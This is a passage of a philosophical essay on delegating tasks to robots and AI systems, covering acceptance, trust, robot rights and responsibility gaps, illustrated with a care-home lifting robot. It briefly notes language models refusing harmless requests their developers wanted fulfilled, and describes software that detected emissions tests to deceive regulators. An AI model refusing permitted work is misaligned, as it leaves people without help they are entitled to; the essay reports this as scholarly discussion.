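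The start button matters less to this argument than the paper's title suggests. Calderonio emphasises that organisms act without any external trigger, while a program does nothing until something activates it. But a delegate doesn't need that kind of initiative. The restaurant's chef hired nobody until the owner asked him to, and his agreement was no less valid for that. Calderonio's example of an alarm clock is more relevant. The alarm wakes the sleeper whether he likes it or not, but he can still stay in bed. Only this ability to decline bears on acceptance. A program that started itself every morning and searched for tasks would be a counterexample to the claim about start buttons, but it might still be unable to turn a task down.

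### Delegating to a door

Some sociologists have long used "delegation" for giving tasks to things that cannot accept them. In *Mixing Humans and Nonhumans Together* (1988), published under the pseudonym Jim Johnson, Bruno Latour wrote about a door-closer. People tend to leave doors open. A building's owner could try to discipline everyone who does so, or pay a porter, who might be bored or absent. A spring does the porter's work, and Latour says that people have delegated the work to it.

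The spring then makes work for other people. A strong one slams the door, so anyone passing through has to be quick. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but it stores energy from whoever pushes the door, and a small child or a frail grandmother may not push hard enough to get in. Latour used Madeleine Akrich's term "prescription" for the behaviour that a device imposes on people.

Akrich's *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992) traces such demands back to designers. Designers have to guess who will use a product, what those people can do and where they will be, and they build these guesses into it. Akrich calls the result a script. One of her cases is a solar lighting kit meant for poorer countries. The designers worried that people would damage it, so they gave it non-standard plugs and fixed-length wires. Households found it hard to fit the kit to their rooms or to repair it with parts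 from a local shop.

The lifting robot has a script too. It might require a resident who can lean forward when told to and whose chair is roughly standard height. Care workers have to keep its path clear of footstools and keep it charged, so the manager's staff gained new tasks when she delegated the lifting. None of this appears in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, which describes the minds of a delegator and a delegate. In the theory, the resident is only part of the task, and the designers hardly appear. Yet one resident on the east corridor has to wait for a human carer because of a weight limit that an engineer set years ago in another country.

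Latour's work only partly supports the sceptics. He describes people and things in the same vocabulary and counts both as actors, so he would not have accepted that delegating to a door is just a figure of speech. A sceptic can still accept his account of how work and demands move between people and things without accepting his view of agency. *AI, agency and responsibility* (2019) shows one way of doing this, by combining the causal agency of artefacts with the intentional agency of humans. It uses the case of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. The fraud depended on the software, but only people intended to deceive the regulators.

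Responsibility is easier to assign for fraud, which somebody intends, than for the unintended effects that Katinka Waelbers considers in *Technological Delegation* (2009). Technologies change what people do as well as carrying out their aims, so the results often differ from what designers and users had in mind. Theories that tie responsibility to intention and foresight are of little help with such effects, and Waelbers concludes that we need to reinterpret responsibility. Suppose that residents whom a robot lifts smoothly every morning gradually lose strength in their legs. Neither the manager nor the manufacturer wanted this, and perhaps neither could have predicted it. But if both had a duty to look for such effects once the robot was in use, each could still be held responsible for failing to look.

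Calderonio has more trouble with harms that appear months or years later. He assigns the whole output of a system to the person who started it, but he admits that these harms don't fit the usual categories of intent, fault and causation. He is inclined to hold the person responsible anyway. The artefact account seems better suited to such harms because it covers the designers as well as the person who started the system.

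### When the system declines

Calderonio's third step, that a program cannot oppose its activation, may look out of date. Assistants built on large language models decline some requests, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon. The ticket agent might decline to pay with a card that clearly belongs to someone else. If a system can decline some requests, perhaps it accepts the ones it carries out.

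Calderonio anticipates this. He considers a program with a clause that lets it disregard instructions, either on ethical grounds or at random, and replies that the programmer laid down the refusal in advance, so the will that opposes the user's is the programmer's. This is convincing for the lifting robot, which returns "declined" for a resident above its weight limit because somebody chose the limit. It is less convincing for a language model. Developers train these models largely on examples and feedback, without writing a rule for each case, and the models sometimes refuse harmless requests that the developers would have liked them to fulfil. It is odd to call such a refusal the developers' will, but it doesn't follow that it is the machine's, because it may be nobody's.

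Knowing where a refusal came from doesn't settle whose refusal it is, either. If the chef refuses to hire a fifteen-year-old for night shifts, his scruple also has a history, in his upbringing and training. Calderonio answers the comparison between machines and children by saying that children grow out of their parents' control, whereas an AI system always needs an input. That is a reason to think the system remains dependent, but it has no bearing on whose refusal it is when the system refuses.

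The sceptic has a better reply, based on what happens when the system does *not* refuse. Once the chef has said yes, he has to ask the owner to release him if he wants to back out. After the ticket agent has replied "Sure, I'll book that for you", its computational state has changed, but it is hard to find anything it now owes. A station barrier rejects invalid tickets, and nobody infers that it has made a commitment to the passengers it lets through. A refusal shows that a system sorts requests, but to show that it accepts them, we would need some reason to think that going ahead binds it.

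The robot's message is still useful. When a person accepts a task, the acceptance assures the delegator that she can plan on the task being done, and it also gives her a claim on the delegate. A robot that checks its battery and weight limit before returning "accepted" can provide that assurance, possibly better than a chef who says yes to everything, but it cannot give her a claim. The assurance makes it worth building machines that check before they start, though it gives the delegator little reason to feel let down by them if they fail.

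The person who delegates may still have a claim on somebody else. If Calderonio is right that the refusals express the will of the people who built the system, the agreements presumably express it too. The ticket agent's "Sure" could then be the company's acceptance, delivered by the software. Similarly, when a customer puts a coin in a vending machine, the owner, not the machine, owes her a drink or her money back. This fits Fossa's picture of trust passing through the machine, and it suggests that Calderonio's fourth step is too strong. Although the program itself accepts nothing, the act need not be one-sided if a company accepts the task through it. How much the company has taken on is a separate question, and its terms of service may well exclude any guarantee.

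### People who cannot refuse

A sergeant orders a conscript to guard a gate overnight, and the conscript will be punished if he refuses. By the test of acceptance, the sergeant has not delegated the guarding to him. Calderonio accepts something close to this, noting that responsibility does not pass to a delegate whom the delegator forces to perform the task, because a forced action lacks the delegate's will. So his test separates willing delegates from forced ones, and it puts some humans in the same group as machines.

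His sources here include Italian legal writing on the delegation of functions in workplace safety. Insisting on express acceptance makes sense in that setting, since the delegate may be taking on serious legal liability. It fails as a general test because people can be obliged to do a task by their role or by someone's authority over them, without having agreed to that particular task. If the conscript at the gate falls asleep, the sergeant can blame him, and never having agreed to the task is a weak excuse. A parent can expect a ten-year-old to explain why the cat has had no dinner, even if the child never expressly agreed to feed it.

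The conscript differs from the lifting robot in other ways. He understands what the sergeant expects of him, and he could disobey and take the punishment. He may resent the order, and the sergeant might wrong him by giving it, for instance for the third night running. None of this depends on his having accepted the task. The sceptics would therefore do better to argue from the broader premise that machines cannot have obligations, however they come by their tasks.

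That premise then needs its own defence. Zanotti and colleagues assume it of present systems, and treat machines with intentions, consciousness and free will as conjecture, at least for now. Not everyone who ties trust to goodwill excludes machines permanently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports the philosopher Karen Jones's 1996 view that machinery can only be relied on but agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted. On a view like hers, whether a given machine can be trusted depends on whether it has a will, which the definition of "trust" does not settle.

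### A complaint against whom?

The traveller's agent has bought him a ticket for the wrong Friday. He may swear at it, but on the sceptical account he has no grounds to reproach it. His complaint is against people, perhaps those at the company that runs the agent, if the company advertised that it could read a calendar.

Viehoff (2023) explains in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that the philosopher Philip Nickel divides the traveller's attitude in two. When people give a system discretion over something they value, they expect it to serve its purpose, and they also think that it *ought* to. If it fails, they blame its designer. Nickel calls this trust in the machine, and means it literally. Fossa would not call it that, but the two agree that a disappointed user should turn to the designer.

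In the care home, there are more people to complain to. When the robot lowers a resident too quickly, the fault may lie with the designer who set the speed, the factory that fitted a bad sensor, the seller who called the machine suitable for frail people, or the manager who never read the manual. Fossa lists those who design, make, sell and deploy a machine, and complaints can go to any of them. The resident's own complaint is mainly against the home, since the home promised to look after her and the manufacturer, as far as she knows, promised her nothing. If everyone on the list was careful, there may be a responsibility gap, and she has nobody to reproach. Calderonio would still blame whoever started the robot, on the ground that anyone can foresee that an autonomous system may make errors. This claim is much stronger than Fossa's, and it is harsh on a manager who took every reasonable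 precaution.

Viehoff raises the difficulty that if trusting a machine is a category mistake, so is distrusting it. But a care worker who says "I don't trust that thing" is giving a useful warning, and correcting her would be pedantic. A sceptic can translate her remark as "I don't think it's safe" or "I don't believe the people who sold it to us", and little seems to be lost. Viehoff himself suggests that either concept would do if everyone shared it and knew what they were doing, but people often don't. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* describes users who develop something resembling interpersonal trust in a robot that cannot be trustworthy. The distinction between trust and reliance matters a good deal for a resident who believes that the robot cares whether she falls.

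Once the manager knows that she is only relying on the robot, the distinction helps her less. In the robot's first week she watches every lift, and by the third month she has stopped watching. Some philosophers would say that she begins to trust it when she stops. On C. Thi Nguyen's account, which Viehoff discusses, to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will fail, as people do with climbing ropes and the ground. The sceptics would call her attitude "reliance" in both the first week and the third month, so their term doesn't help her decide whether she was right to stop watching.

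Donati argues that a comparison with inanimate objects misses the moral complexity of these relations, and contrasts an assistive robot with a thermostat. A malfunctioning thermostat usually causes discomfort, while an assistive robot helps, makes decisions and supports an elderly person in her daily life. A sceptic can reply that higher stakes create heavier duties for the people around the robot and none for the robot. That seems right, but the shelf is still a poor comparison because it has no discretion. It only has to hold, and if it collapses, someone can usually find out whether the carpenter did a bad job. The robot decides when to begin a lift and how fast to go, and some of its failures will come from combinations of circumstances that no designer considered. The more discretion a machine has, the harder it is to trace a disappointment to a person who broke faith, and Fossa's account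 can't explain betrayal without such a person.

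## The robot as a partner with duties and claims

Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, argues that robots of a certain kind could owe things to the people they work with, and that those people could owe things to them. When a lift goes wrong and nobody who built, sold or deployed the robot was careless, a care worker may well complain about the robot itself. On Löhr's view, a robot of that kind could be the right target for her complaint, though the sceptics disagree.

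Löhr starts from the small claims that people have on one another when they do something together. Two friends are hiking, and one gets tired and walks off without a word. The other had a right to be told and now has a claim to an explanation. No court enforces such claims, and the friend's protest is usually enough. The claims are also directed, meaning that the hiker who left owes the explanation only to the other friend. In the definition Löhr takes from legal philosophy, A has a claim right that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The restaurant owner has such a claim on her chef once he has agreed to do the hiring.

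Löhr extends the hikers example to robots by looking at how people talk. Criticising someone presupposes that they had no right to act as they did, and praising them presupposes that they did more than they had to. People also use criticism to tell a partner on what terms they are willing to continue, and praise to encourage the partner. Löhr suggests that a word's function mainly determines where people can use it correctly. If criticising a robot serves the same function as criticising a person, then the criticism is appropriate, and so is its presupposition that the robot had a duty. Löhr doesn't claim to have proved this link between function and correct use, but he thinks it is plausible enough to make robot rights conceivable.

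Löhr's argument does not depend on consciousness. Suppose the abandoned hiker were a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Löhr thinks her friend would still owe her an explanation, and he sees no reason to treat a robot differently if it behaved as she does.

Few existing robots would qualify, and perhaps none. Löhr uses the name "cooperobs" for robots that can tell justified criticism from unjustified, change their behaviour in response, criticise their partners and refuse to work with them. In one of his examples, a family member called John keeps pushing the household robot. It warns him that he will get no sandwiches if he goes on, remembers his face and makes him nothing until he apologises. If he then pushes it again, an apology is no longer enough. Calderonio would object that the refusal belongs to whoever wrote the program. Löhr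 acknowledges that somebody programmed the robot to refuse, but he thinks this doesn't matter because the refusal has the same effect. For simpler machines he agrees with the sceptics. A hiker who abandons an ordinary hired robot on a mountain owes his explanation to the hire company.

Fossa would send every disappointed user to the people behind the machine. Löhr replies that these people can't always give the user what he is asking for. A cooperob that oversalts the soup can offer a reason (it will add water later), an excuse (the measurement was wrong) or an apology. The company can only explain the algorithm, much as a neuroscientist could only describe the brain of a boy who had spilled his milk. Löhr adds that the company is not responsible for the robot's mistake. That may be acceptable when the mistake is oversalted soup, but no care home would accept it if a robot dropped a resident.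 One party can also give an explanation that another owes, as hotel receptionists often do for the hotel.

The weakest step in Löhr's argument is the inference from the job that talk does to the truth of what it presupposes, because talk can do its job even when what it presupposes is false. On Christmas Eve, parents get their children to bed by telling them that Father Christmas won't come while they are awake. This works well, but it isn't evidence that he is coming. Löhr could answer that claims within a shared activity are more like the rules of chess, which exist only because players follow them. Someone who moves his king three squares has made an illegal move even if his opponent is a computer. But Löhr's argument requires that people can wrong robots, and it is odd to say that this player has wronged the computer.

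### Trust without a decision

People and robots might also become partners by sharing a life. Sweeney (2023) considers a proposal by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh that trust is built on social relations. Coeckelbergh thinks that people usually find themselves already trusting those they live among, and start weighing the evidence only if something makes them doubt. Most theories of trust instead start with two separate individuals, one of whom assesses the other and then decides whether to trust. A resident who has leaned into the same robot's padded arms every morning for a year may trust it in the way Coeckelbergh describes, without ever having decided to.

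This is probably a better description of the care home than any theory in which the resident calculates risks. It also explains why the manager stopped watching the lifts, but it doesn't settle whether she was right to. Sweeney holds that trust in a social robot, unlike trust in a person, must rest on an independent judgement of how reliable the product is. This distinction is reasonable. A colleague's kindness over a year is some evidence of how she will behave on a bad night, since both come from the same character. But a robot's friendly voice and its grip come from different components, so a manufacturer can improve the voice without changing the grip.

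Donati thinks that trust lies on a spectrum and that artificial agents belong somewhere in the middle, where we do more than rely on them but do not fully trust them. She argues that treating them as inanimate objects is a mistake, even if treating them as moral agents may be one too. Her main example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid a collision and has to put either its passengers or some pedestrians at risk. People who get into such a car rely on it both to drive smoothly and to make a choice that their society could defend. Donati concedes that a landmine also has grave moral effects, but she distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon, which assesses a situation before it acts.

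The example shows that some machines now have discretion over matters of life and death. It doesn't show that the car owes its passengers anything, because the moral weight of a choice doesn't establish the standing of whatever makes it. Donati offers her view as a sketch and doesn't specify what increases along the spectrum towards people.

Donati discusses one theory that gives machines obligations outright. Simion and Kelp hold that a system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function. The function may be what its designers intended, or what it has to do reliably to remain useful. The lifting robot would then have an obligation to lift gently. Donati objects that this leaves out the moral dimension, and she seems to be right, because a heart has an obligation to pump in the same sense, yet a patient whose heart fails has no moral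 complaint against it.

### Two men and a piano

Miller (2025) gives the most detailed reply to the partnership view in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, while allowing robots a good deal. The paper begins with two men lifting a piano onto a truck. Each man's end is to have the piano on the truck, and neither can achieve it alone. Each lifts because he believes the other is lifting, and both know this. Miller calls an end held in this interdependent way a collective end, and an action directed at one a joint action. Two soldiers who happen to fire at the same drone have the same end, but it isn't collective, because either could have destroyed the drone alone.

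Robots could carry one or both ends of the piano. The two carriers could adjust to each other's movements without one directing and the other merely assisting. In Miller's view, however, a robot has no beliefs or goals, only a function that somebody programmed into it, so he calls what two robots do together a "joint doing". If a man and a robot carry the piano, the man's part is an action and the robot's is a doing, but they can still get it onto the truck. The same applies when a care worker and a lifting robot raise a resident together.

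Miller accepts that robots can occupy simple organisational roles, such as moving furniture around a warehouse every day. He excludes them from institutional roles such as doctor, teacher or police officer. Rights and duties, many of them moral, partly define these roles. A person in such a role is under an authority and must be able to justify his conduct to it, whereas a robot is only under someone's control. So the lifting robot can take a care worker's place on the rota without becoming a carer, and only its operators, designers and owners are accountable for what it does.

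Miller gives two reasons for the exclusion. One is that robots don't choose their ultimate ends, so they can't help decide what an institution's ends mean in practice. His example is the Second World War, in which "winning" came to include dropping atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a decision that nobody could have inferred from past wars. Care homes face a smaller version of the problem when they decide whether looking after a resident well means getting her up every morning or letting her sleep when she wants to.

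The other reason is that robots cannot recognise moral properties, so engineers have to give them physical stand-ins, such as "do not fire at bipeds without a weapon or a uniform" for "do not kill the innocent". These stand-ins fail in important cases, because spies and terrorists try to look like everyone else. Similarly, the lifting robot might take a resident leaning forward as consent, though she may be doing so because she is frightened and a machine has told her to.

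Miller limits his claims to existing robots and those of the near future, and one of them already looks dated. He says that robots can do only specialised tasks under precise rules, but software can now work out what a traveller means by "not too expensive", and a language model can discuss at length whether a frightened resident has consented. Miller could answer that producing the right words about consent is not the same as acting for the sake of consent. He thinks that moral judgement arguably requires moral emotions, and that robots care about nothing, not even themselves. The rest of his argument therefore does not depend on the dated claim.

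Löhr doesn't require joint action in Miller's demanding sense, only "some kind of proto cooperation", such as a game of tennis against a robot. The two disagree about what a failure in that cooperation is. Löhr thinks the diner with the oversalted soup has a claim to an apology from the robot. Miller would say the equipment needed adjusting, because he thinks a robot can fail at a joint task only in the way that a car's brakes can fail.

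### Values that somebody else installed

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot might not be morally responsible even if it had everything robots are said to lack, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its own values. Their reason is how the robot came to have these things, so the argument would still apply if engineers added them to later models.

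The argument depends on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has settled on a broader life. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life whenever she thinks about it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, though their minds match in every relevant way. He calls a value compelled if the agent cannot shed it. On his view, an agent holds a compelled value authentically only if she arranged the compulsion herself.

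Hakli and Mäkelä think this describes robots, including those that learn. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a goal, such as a reward function (a formula that scores its results). Without a goal, it would do nothing. Somebody else installed the goal and the robot can't remove it, so the robot isn't responsible for the actions that result from it.

The standard objection is that people don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence is what matters. They imagine a boy who takes on the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After years of killing he begins to doubt, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. It is much harder to imagine a robot giving up the goal that drives its learning.

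The reply works for the mercenary, but less well for the fear of pain or a parent's love for a baby. Nobody chooses these, hardly anyone can shed them, and people are still responsible for much of what they do because of them. Hakli and Mäkelä can't answer that evolution, unlike an engineer, is not an agent, because they accept that compulsion needs no agent behind it. They could say that people have many other values to set against the ones they can't shed, but then responsibility would depend on how much of a robot's outlook its installed goal controls. There would be a much stronger case for holding a robot responsible if it had many aims it could weigh against each other than if its only goal was the number of lifts per hour. Hakli and Mäkelä describe their purpose as diagnostic. They want to support the common intuition that robots aren't responsible, and don't claim to have settled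 the matter.

Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right, a robot might still have a duty to its delegator to perform a task. A ten-year-old who forgets to feed the cat has failed to do something she owed her parents, though few people would blame her as they would blame an adult. Most of Löhr's claims are similarly modest. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that a robot can accept a task, because a robot that can't help wanting to say yes has hardly agreed.

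### Delegating to a reluctant robot

Löhr's argument rests on what people would consider appropriate to say to robots. It is easier to measure how much work people would give robots. For *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) recruited 500 Italian speakers online and analysed the answers of 373, after excluding those who rushed or failed an attention check. Each participant instructed NAO, a humanoid robot, to build a tower of four coloured pieces, and each instruction played a video of the robot carrying it out.

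The researchers created eight versions of the robot by varying three things independently. The robot either completed the tower or failed. It gave either literal help, moving only the piece the participant had named, or over help, moving the next piece as well. Its manner was either agreeable or disagreeable. The agreeable robot stood up, gestured, kept eye contact and said how great it was to work together. The disagreeable one stayed seated, called the job boring and said it hoped the job would soon be over.

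Participants then rated the robot on scales of cognitive trust, which included competence and adherence to instructions, and affective trust, which included friendliness and pleasantness. They also chose, on a five-point scale, how closely they would direct the robot in building another tower.

| Average rating | Robot succeeded | Robot failed | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
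| Cognitive trust (1 to 6) | 4.61 | 2.96 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Affective trust (1 to 6) | 3.86 | 3.10 | 4.01 | 2.95 |
| Delegation (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 2.64 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Success raised cognitive trust by 1.72 standard deviations and delegation by 0.88, both large effects. The robot's manner affected how much people liked it, but had no overall effect on how much they would delegate to it. Over help made no overall difference to any of the three ratings. But when the robot was agreeable, people delegated more to it after over help than after literal help if it succeeded (4.15 against 3.27), and less if it failed (2.16 against 3.03).

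Cantucci and colleagues define the top of the delegation scale as full control by the user, yet they read high scores as more delegation. They presumably reversed the scale before the analysis, and if they didn't, the main result on delegation is the opposite of what they report. They also conclude that competence made no difference to delegation when the robot was disagreeable. It evidently did, since their averages for that robot are about 4.1 after success and between 2.2 and 2.8 after failure.

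Participants gave a robot that grumbled about the job roughly as much to do as a cheerful one. Sceptics can take this as a sign that people treat robots as tools, but many employers would also give work to a surly colleague who gets it done. The study can't settle which reading is right because the researchers didn't ask participants whether a robot that failed owed anyone an apology. Even if participants had said it did, their answers would have shown only what people believe about robots, and those beliefs can be wrong. Research on perceived minds, such as Sun and colleagues' work on theory of mind and virtual robots, has the same limit, since people might delegate more to a robot that seems to understand them whether or not it understands anything.

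Experiments could still test one of Löhr's premises, that criticism serves the same function with robots as with people. Researchers could let some users criticise a robot that is able to respond, give others only a reset button, and compare how well the two groups work with the robot. If both groups did equally well, that would be evidence against Löhr's premise.

### If the delegate had interests of its own

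A delegate that could suffer, or that wanted things for itself, would raise the question of whether it had claims beyond the claims to cooperation discussed so far. Miller thinks that existing robots have no properties that could ground moral rights, but he mentions that the capacity for pleasure and pain might ground them in animals. Having that capacity does not give a being duties. A rider has to rest her horse and give it water, though the horse has no duties to her. The robot that Hakli and Mäkelä imagine, conscious and emotional but not responsible, would be in much the same position, with no duties to the manager who had duties to it.

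Löhr's account gives such a robot surprisingly little protection. John had no right to push the household robot because pushing broke the terms on which it worked with him, but Löhr denies that this gives robots a general right not to be harmed. The terms also come from the programmers. If they had programmed the robot to set none, then on this account John could push it without wronging it. That may be acceptable for a machine that feels nothing, but if the robot felt pain, its protection would depend on whether somebody had thought to let it object.

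The simplest way to avoid owing a delegate anything is to build one without interests. Löhr counts the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's 2010 chapter *Robots should be slaves* among the sceptical writings on robot rights. Donati quotes Bryson and a co-author describing artificial agents as "purpose-built artifacts", and cites her view that trust is a relationship between peers, which people and AI systems are not. If designers decide everything a machine is for, they can presumably also leave out anything that would make serving a burden to it, but it is hard to know whether they have. Some refusals by language models arise in training without anyone writing them in. If interests could arise the same way, designers could not exclude them just by deciding to.

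Designers might instead build a robot that does have wants, the strongest of which is to lift residents out of chairs. Its manager could then claim to be doing it a favour by assigning it that work, just as Beth's dean could about her twelve-hour days. If engineered values are compelled in Mele's sense, the robot's enthusiasm is poor evidence that the manager treats it fairly. A right to refuse wouldn't protect it much either, because the people who gave it the right also chose what it would want to refuse.

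It is hard to say what the manager would owe such a robot in practice. The restaurant owner owes her chef information and means, and these duties are easy to apply to a robot, which needs both to work at all. The owner also owes him some limit on what she asks. This is harder to apply, because limits on human work reflect human needs, and a machine that never tires has no use for a day off. The manager would have to find out what was bad for this particular robot. Its refusals might be her best evidence, so she would have a reason to look into them before overriding them. Meanwhile, a resident would be waiting in her chair, and the home has promised to get her up. The manager would therefore need a care worker ready to take over, as she already does in case the robot breaks down.

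## The view that the delegating human stays responsible

Hardly anyone thinks that a present-day robot can be blamed for hurting someone. Most people would look for a human to blame instead. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, calls this the Standard View: humans bear all the moral responsibility for the harm that machines do, and machines bear none. The view is harder to defend when the humans were careful and the machine did something none of them expected.

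### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in 2004. He was writing about machines that keep learning during use and change their own rules as they learn. The manufacturer of such a machine can't predict exactly how it will behave after a year in someone's house, and the owner knows even less. Porter quotes Matthias's conclusion that in a growing class of cases nobody has "enough control over the machine's actions to assume the responsibility for them". If the humans lack the control and knowledge that moral responsibility requires, and the machine can't be responsible either, then nobody is responsible.

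Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender, which would be a war crime if a human pilot did it. Sparrow considers everyone who might be responsible. The programmers' code and the commander's order both left open what the aircraft would do. Punishing the aircraft would be senseless because it cannot suffer.

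Porter thinks Sparrow overstates the problem. The aircraft in Sparrow's example understands the situation, has reasons for what it does and bombs the soldiers deliberately, so it seems as responsible as a human pilot. Sparrow also grants that whoever sends such a weapon into action accepts the risk that it will go wrong. A commander who can't control what the aircraft bombs can still decide whether to take that risk.

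The gap argument is strongest for harms that nobody foresaw and that nobody was negligent in failing to foresee. Porter describes four ways in which such a harm can come about:

| Cause | Did anyone foresee what the machine would do? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes, but not that it would hurt anyone | A study assistant gives a seventeen-year-old graphic accounts of Nazi medical experiments |
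| Genuine accident | Yes, but not how it would combine with something in the surroundings | A missile destroys a munitions factory as planned, and the debris fouls a village's only clean water |
| Emergent behaviour | No | A lifting robot pulls too hard when an unusual request coincides with a loud noise |
| Undetected error | No | A lifting robot mishandles the request because of a bug that careful engineers missed |

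Porter uses an account of control by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to examine whether anyone controls such a machine. On their account, a person has "guidance control" over an action if it comes from her own decisions and responds to her reasons. The lifting robot's movements come from human decisions, since one person put it to work and others determined how it would work. But when its behaviour is emergent, its movements don't respond to anyone's reasons. For example, if a noise in the garden makes the robot pull a resident harder, it is responding to something no engineer or manager would treat as a reason to do so.

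People might also keep control by being able to step in, but this ability is often of little use. In another of Porter's examples, a self-driving car is taking its owner, Jacinta, to the supermarket when a small child runs into the road. The car asks Jacinta to take over but gives her too little time to do so. Porter therefore accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge when the harm happens, but she denies that this leaves nobody responsible.

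### The control paradox

Porter's answer builds on the work of another philosopher, Di Nucci, who points out in *The Control Paradox* (2020) that people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, and then understandably fear that software and robots are taking control away from them.

Both the hope and the fear can be reasonable because a person who delegates can lose control over how a task is done while gaining control over its results. The care-home manager, for example, might bring in lifting robots because care workers sometimes lose their grip at the end of a long shift. She would give up any say over the speed of a particular lift, but more residents would get to their feet safely. If delegators generally aim for more control over results, delegating is a way of exercising control, and someone who insists on doing everything herself may have less control than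 someone who delegates. A restaurant owner who interviewed every kitchen hand in person would control the interviews but would probably have less control over the restaurant as a whole.

This weakens the gap argument, which treats losing control of a machine's movements as losing the control that responsibility requires. However, the manager's better control is over results in general. She may be able to make injuries rarer this year than last and still have had no control over the one that happened on Tuesday. Her control over general results is a good reason to hold her responsible for the policy of using robots, but holding her responsible for Tuesday's injury requires some further connection between the policy and that injury.

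### From the injury back to the decision

Philosophers often make this kind of connection by what they call tracing. A drunk driver who hits a child may have had hardly any control of the car or awareness of the road at that moment. His responsibility for hitting the child traces back to his choice to drink and then drive, which he made while he still had control.

Porter adapts tracing to delegation. She divides the decision to delegate to a machine into three levels. Engineers build the machine and set limits on its behaviour, regulators approve it for a certain use, and somebody puts it to work. Porter calls delegators "principals". The engineers and regulators are high-level principals, and the people who put the machine to work are low-level principals. Both groups are necessary, because the high-level principals make it possible to use the machine and the low-level principals choose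 to use it.

According to what she calls the principal-proxy tracing principle, everyone who makes the decision at one of these levels is as answerable for what the machine causes as if they had acted themselves, even if they did not foresee the harm and could not have stopped it.

Setting a task in motion isn't enough to make someone answerable in this way. Someone who organises a cricket match, for example, isn't responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. But a delegator also authorises the machine to act in a person's place, and Porter argues that the machine then acts in the delegator's name. The idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who called someone acting in another's name an "artificial person". It also resembles Norman and Reed's axiom that whoever acts through another acts himself, but Porter gives a moral argument for her principle.

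For Porter, the principle applies whether or not the machine accepts the task, because delegating means handing over a decision-making function, which a machine can carry out mindlessly. Using her washing machine isn't delegation, because its designers decided in advance what it would do and she chooses only the temperature and the spin. Instructions to a learning system, by contrast, leave part of its behaviour open. Calderonio also keeps responsibility with the human, but for the opposite reason, that nobody has accepted the task.

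Porter also agrees with Di Nucci that people cannot delegate moral responsibility, since it is something they have or deserve. When Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as passing on responsibility, they can at most mean task responsibility.

The principle would be very harsh if being answerable meant being to blame. Porter avoids this with a distinction from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. To attribute a harm to someone is to say that others may fairly ask her to justify it. Whether she is to blame depends on how good her justification is. In Porter's account, a delegator escapes blame for a harm only if she meets three conditions:

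- She was not negligent.
- The assessment of the risk took moral considerations into account, such as whether the people at risk also benefit and whether they can refuse.
- The delegation served a purpose good enough to justify exposing people to the risk.

The condition about purpose is unusual because a purpose has to be more than harmless to satisfy it. Porter defends this strictness on the grounds that the machine may behave in ways that nobody expected and nobody can stop in time, and that the harm might not have happened if a person had done the job. She adds that being hurt by a machine may itself be psychologically damaging.

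### Who answers for Tom's injury

In Porter's version of the care home, the manager, David, has brought in robots to help residents stand up from their chairs. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and each robot adapts its speed and pressure to the person it is lifting. One day a resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running in the garden. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast. It wrenches Tom's shoulders and wrists and leaves him in severe pain.

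Porter works through her framework step by step for Jacinta's car. The same steps, applied to Tom, give roughly this division:

| Delegator | What they answer for | What would put them to blame |
|---|---|---|
| David | Using the robots for these residents, including Tom | Bringing them in mainly to save on wages, or giving residents no way to refuse |
| The officials who approved the robot | Judging it safe enough for frail people | Approving it mainly to show off the country's technology |
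| The engineers who signed it off | How it adapts its speed and pressure, and within what limits | Skipping tests in noisy rooms, or putting sales before the residents' safety |

Porter counts as delegators only the people who make the final decision at each level, such as a care-home manager who authorises the robots' use as a policy. Others who were involved would not count, including a care worker who switched the robot on that morning because it was on her rota, the therapists who gave advice, and a scientist whose discovery the engineers used. The delegators are expected to take account of what these people contributed.

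David's purpose seems good, since the robots help the residents and spare the staff heavy, exhausting work. If he was careful, and if Tom could have asked for a care worker instead, David is probably not to blame. The same may be true of the engineers and the officials. They would all then owe Tom an answer, but he would have no good reason to be angry with them. Porter thinks pity or sympathy would be closer to the right attitude.

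It is debatable whether this closes the gap. Porter says that a gap in blame is not a gap in responsibility, and Tom does gain something from the difference. He can ask David why a machine lifts him at all and ask the engineers why it responds to noise, and "these things happen" would not be an adequate answer. But Sparrow wanted to know whom anyone could justly hold to account for a war crime. Porter herself notes that writers on the gap usually have blame and punishment in mind. If nobody deserves blame for Tom's injury, someone who believes in responsibility gaps can say that this was exactly the point. (The philosopher John Danaher even welcomes some gaps, so leaving one open need not be a failure.)

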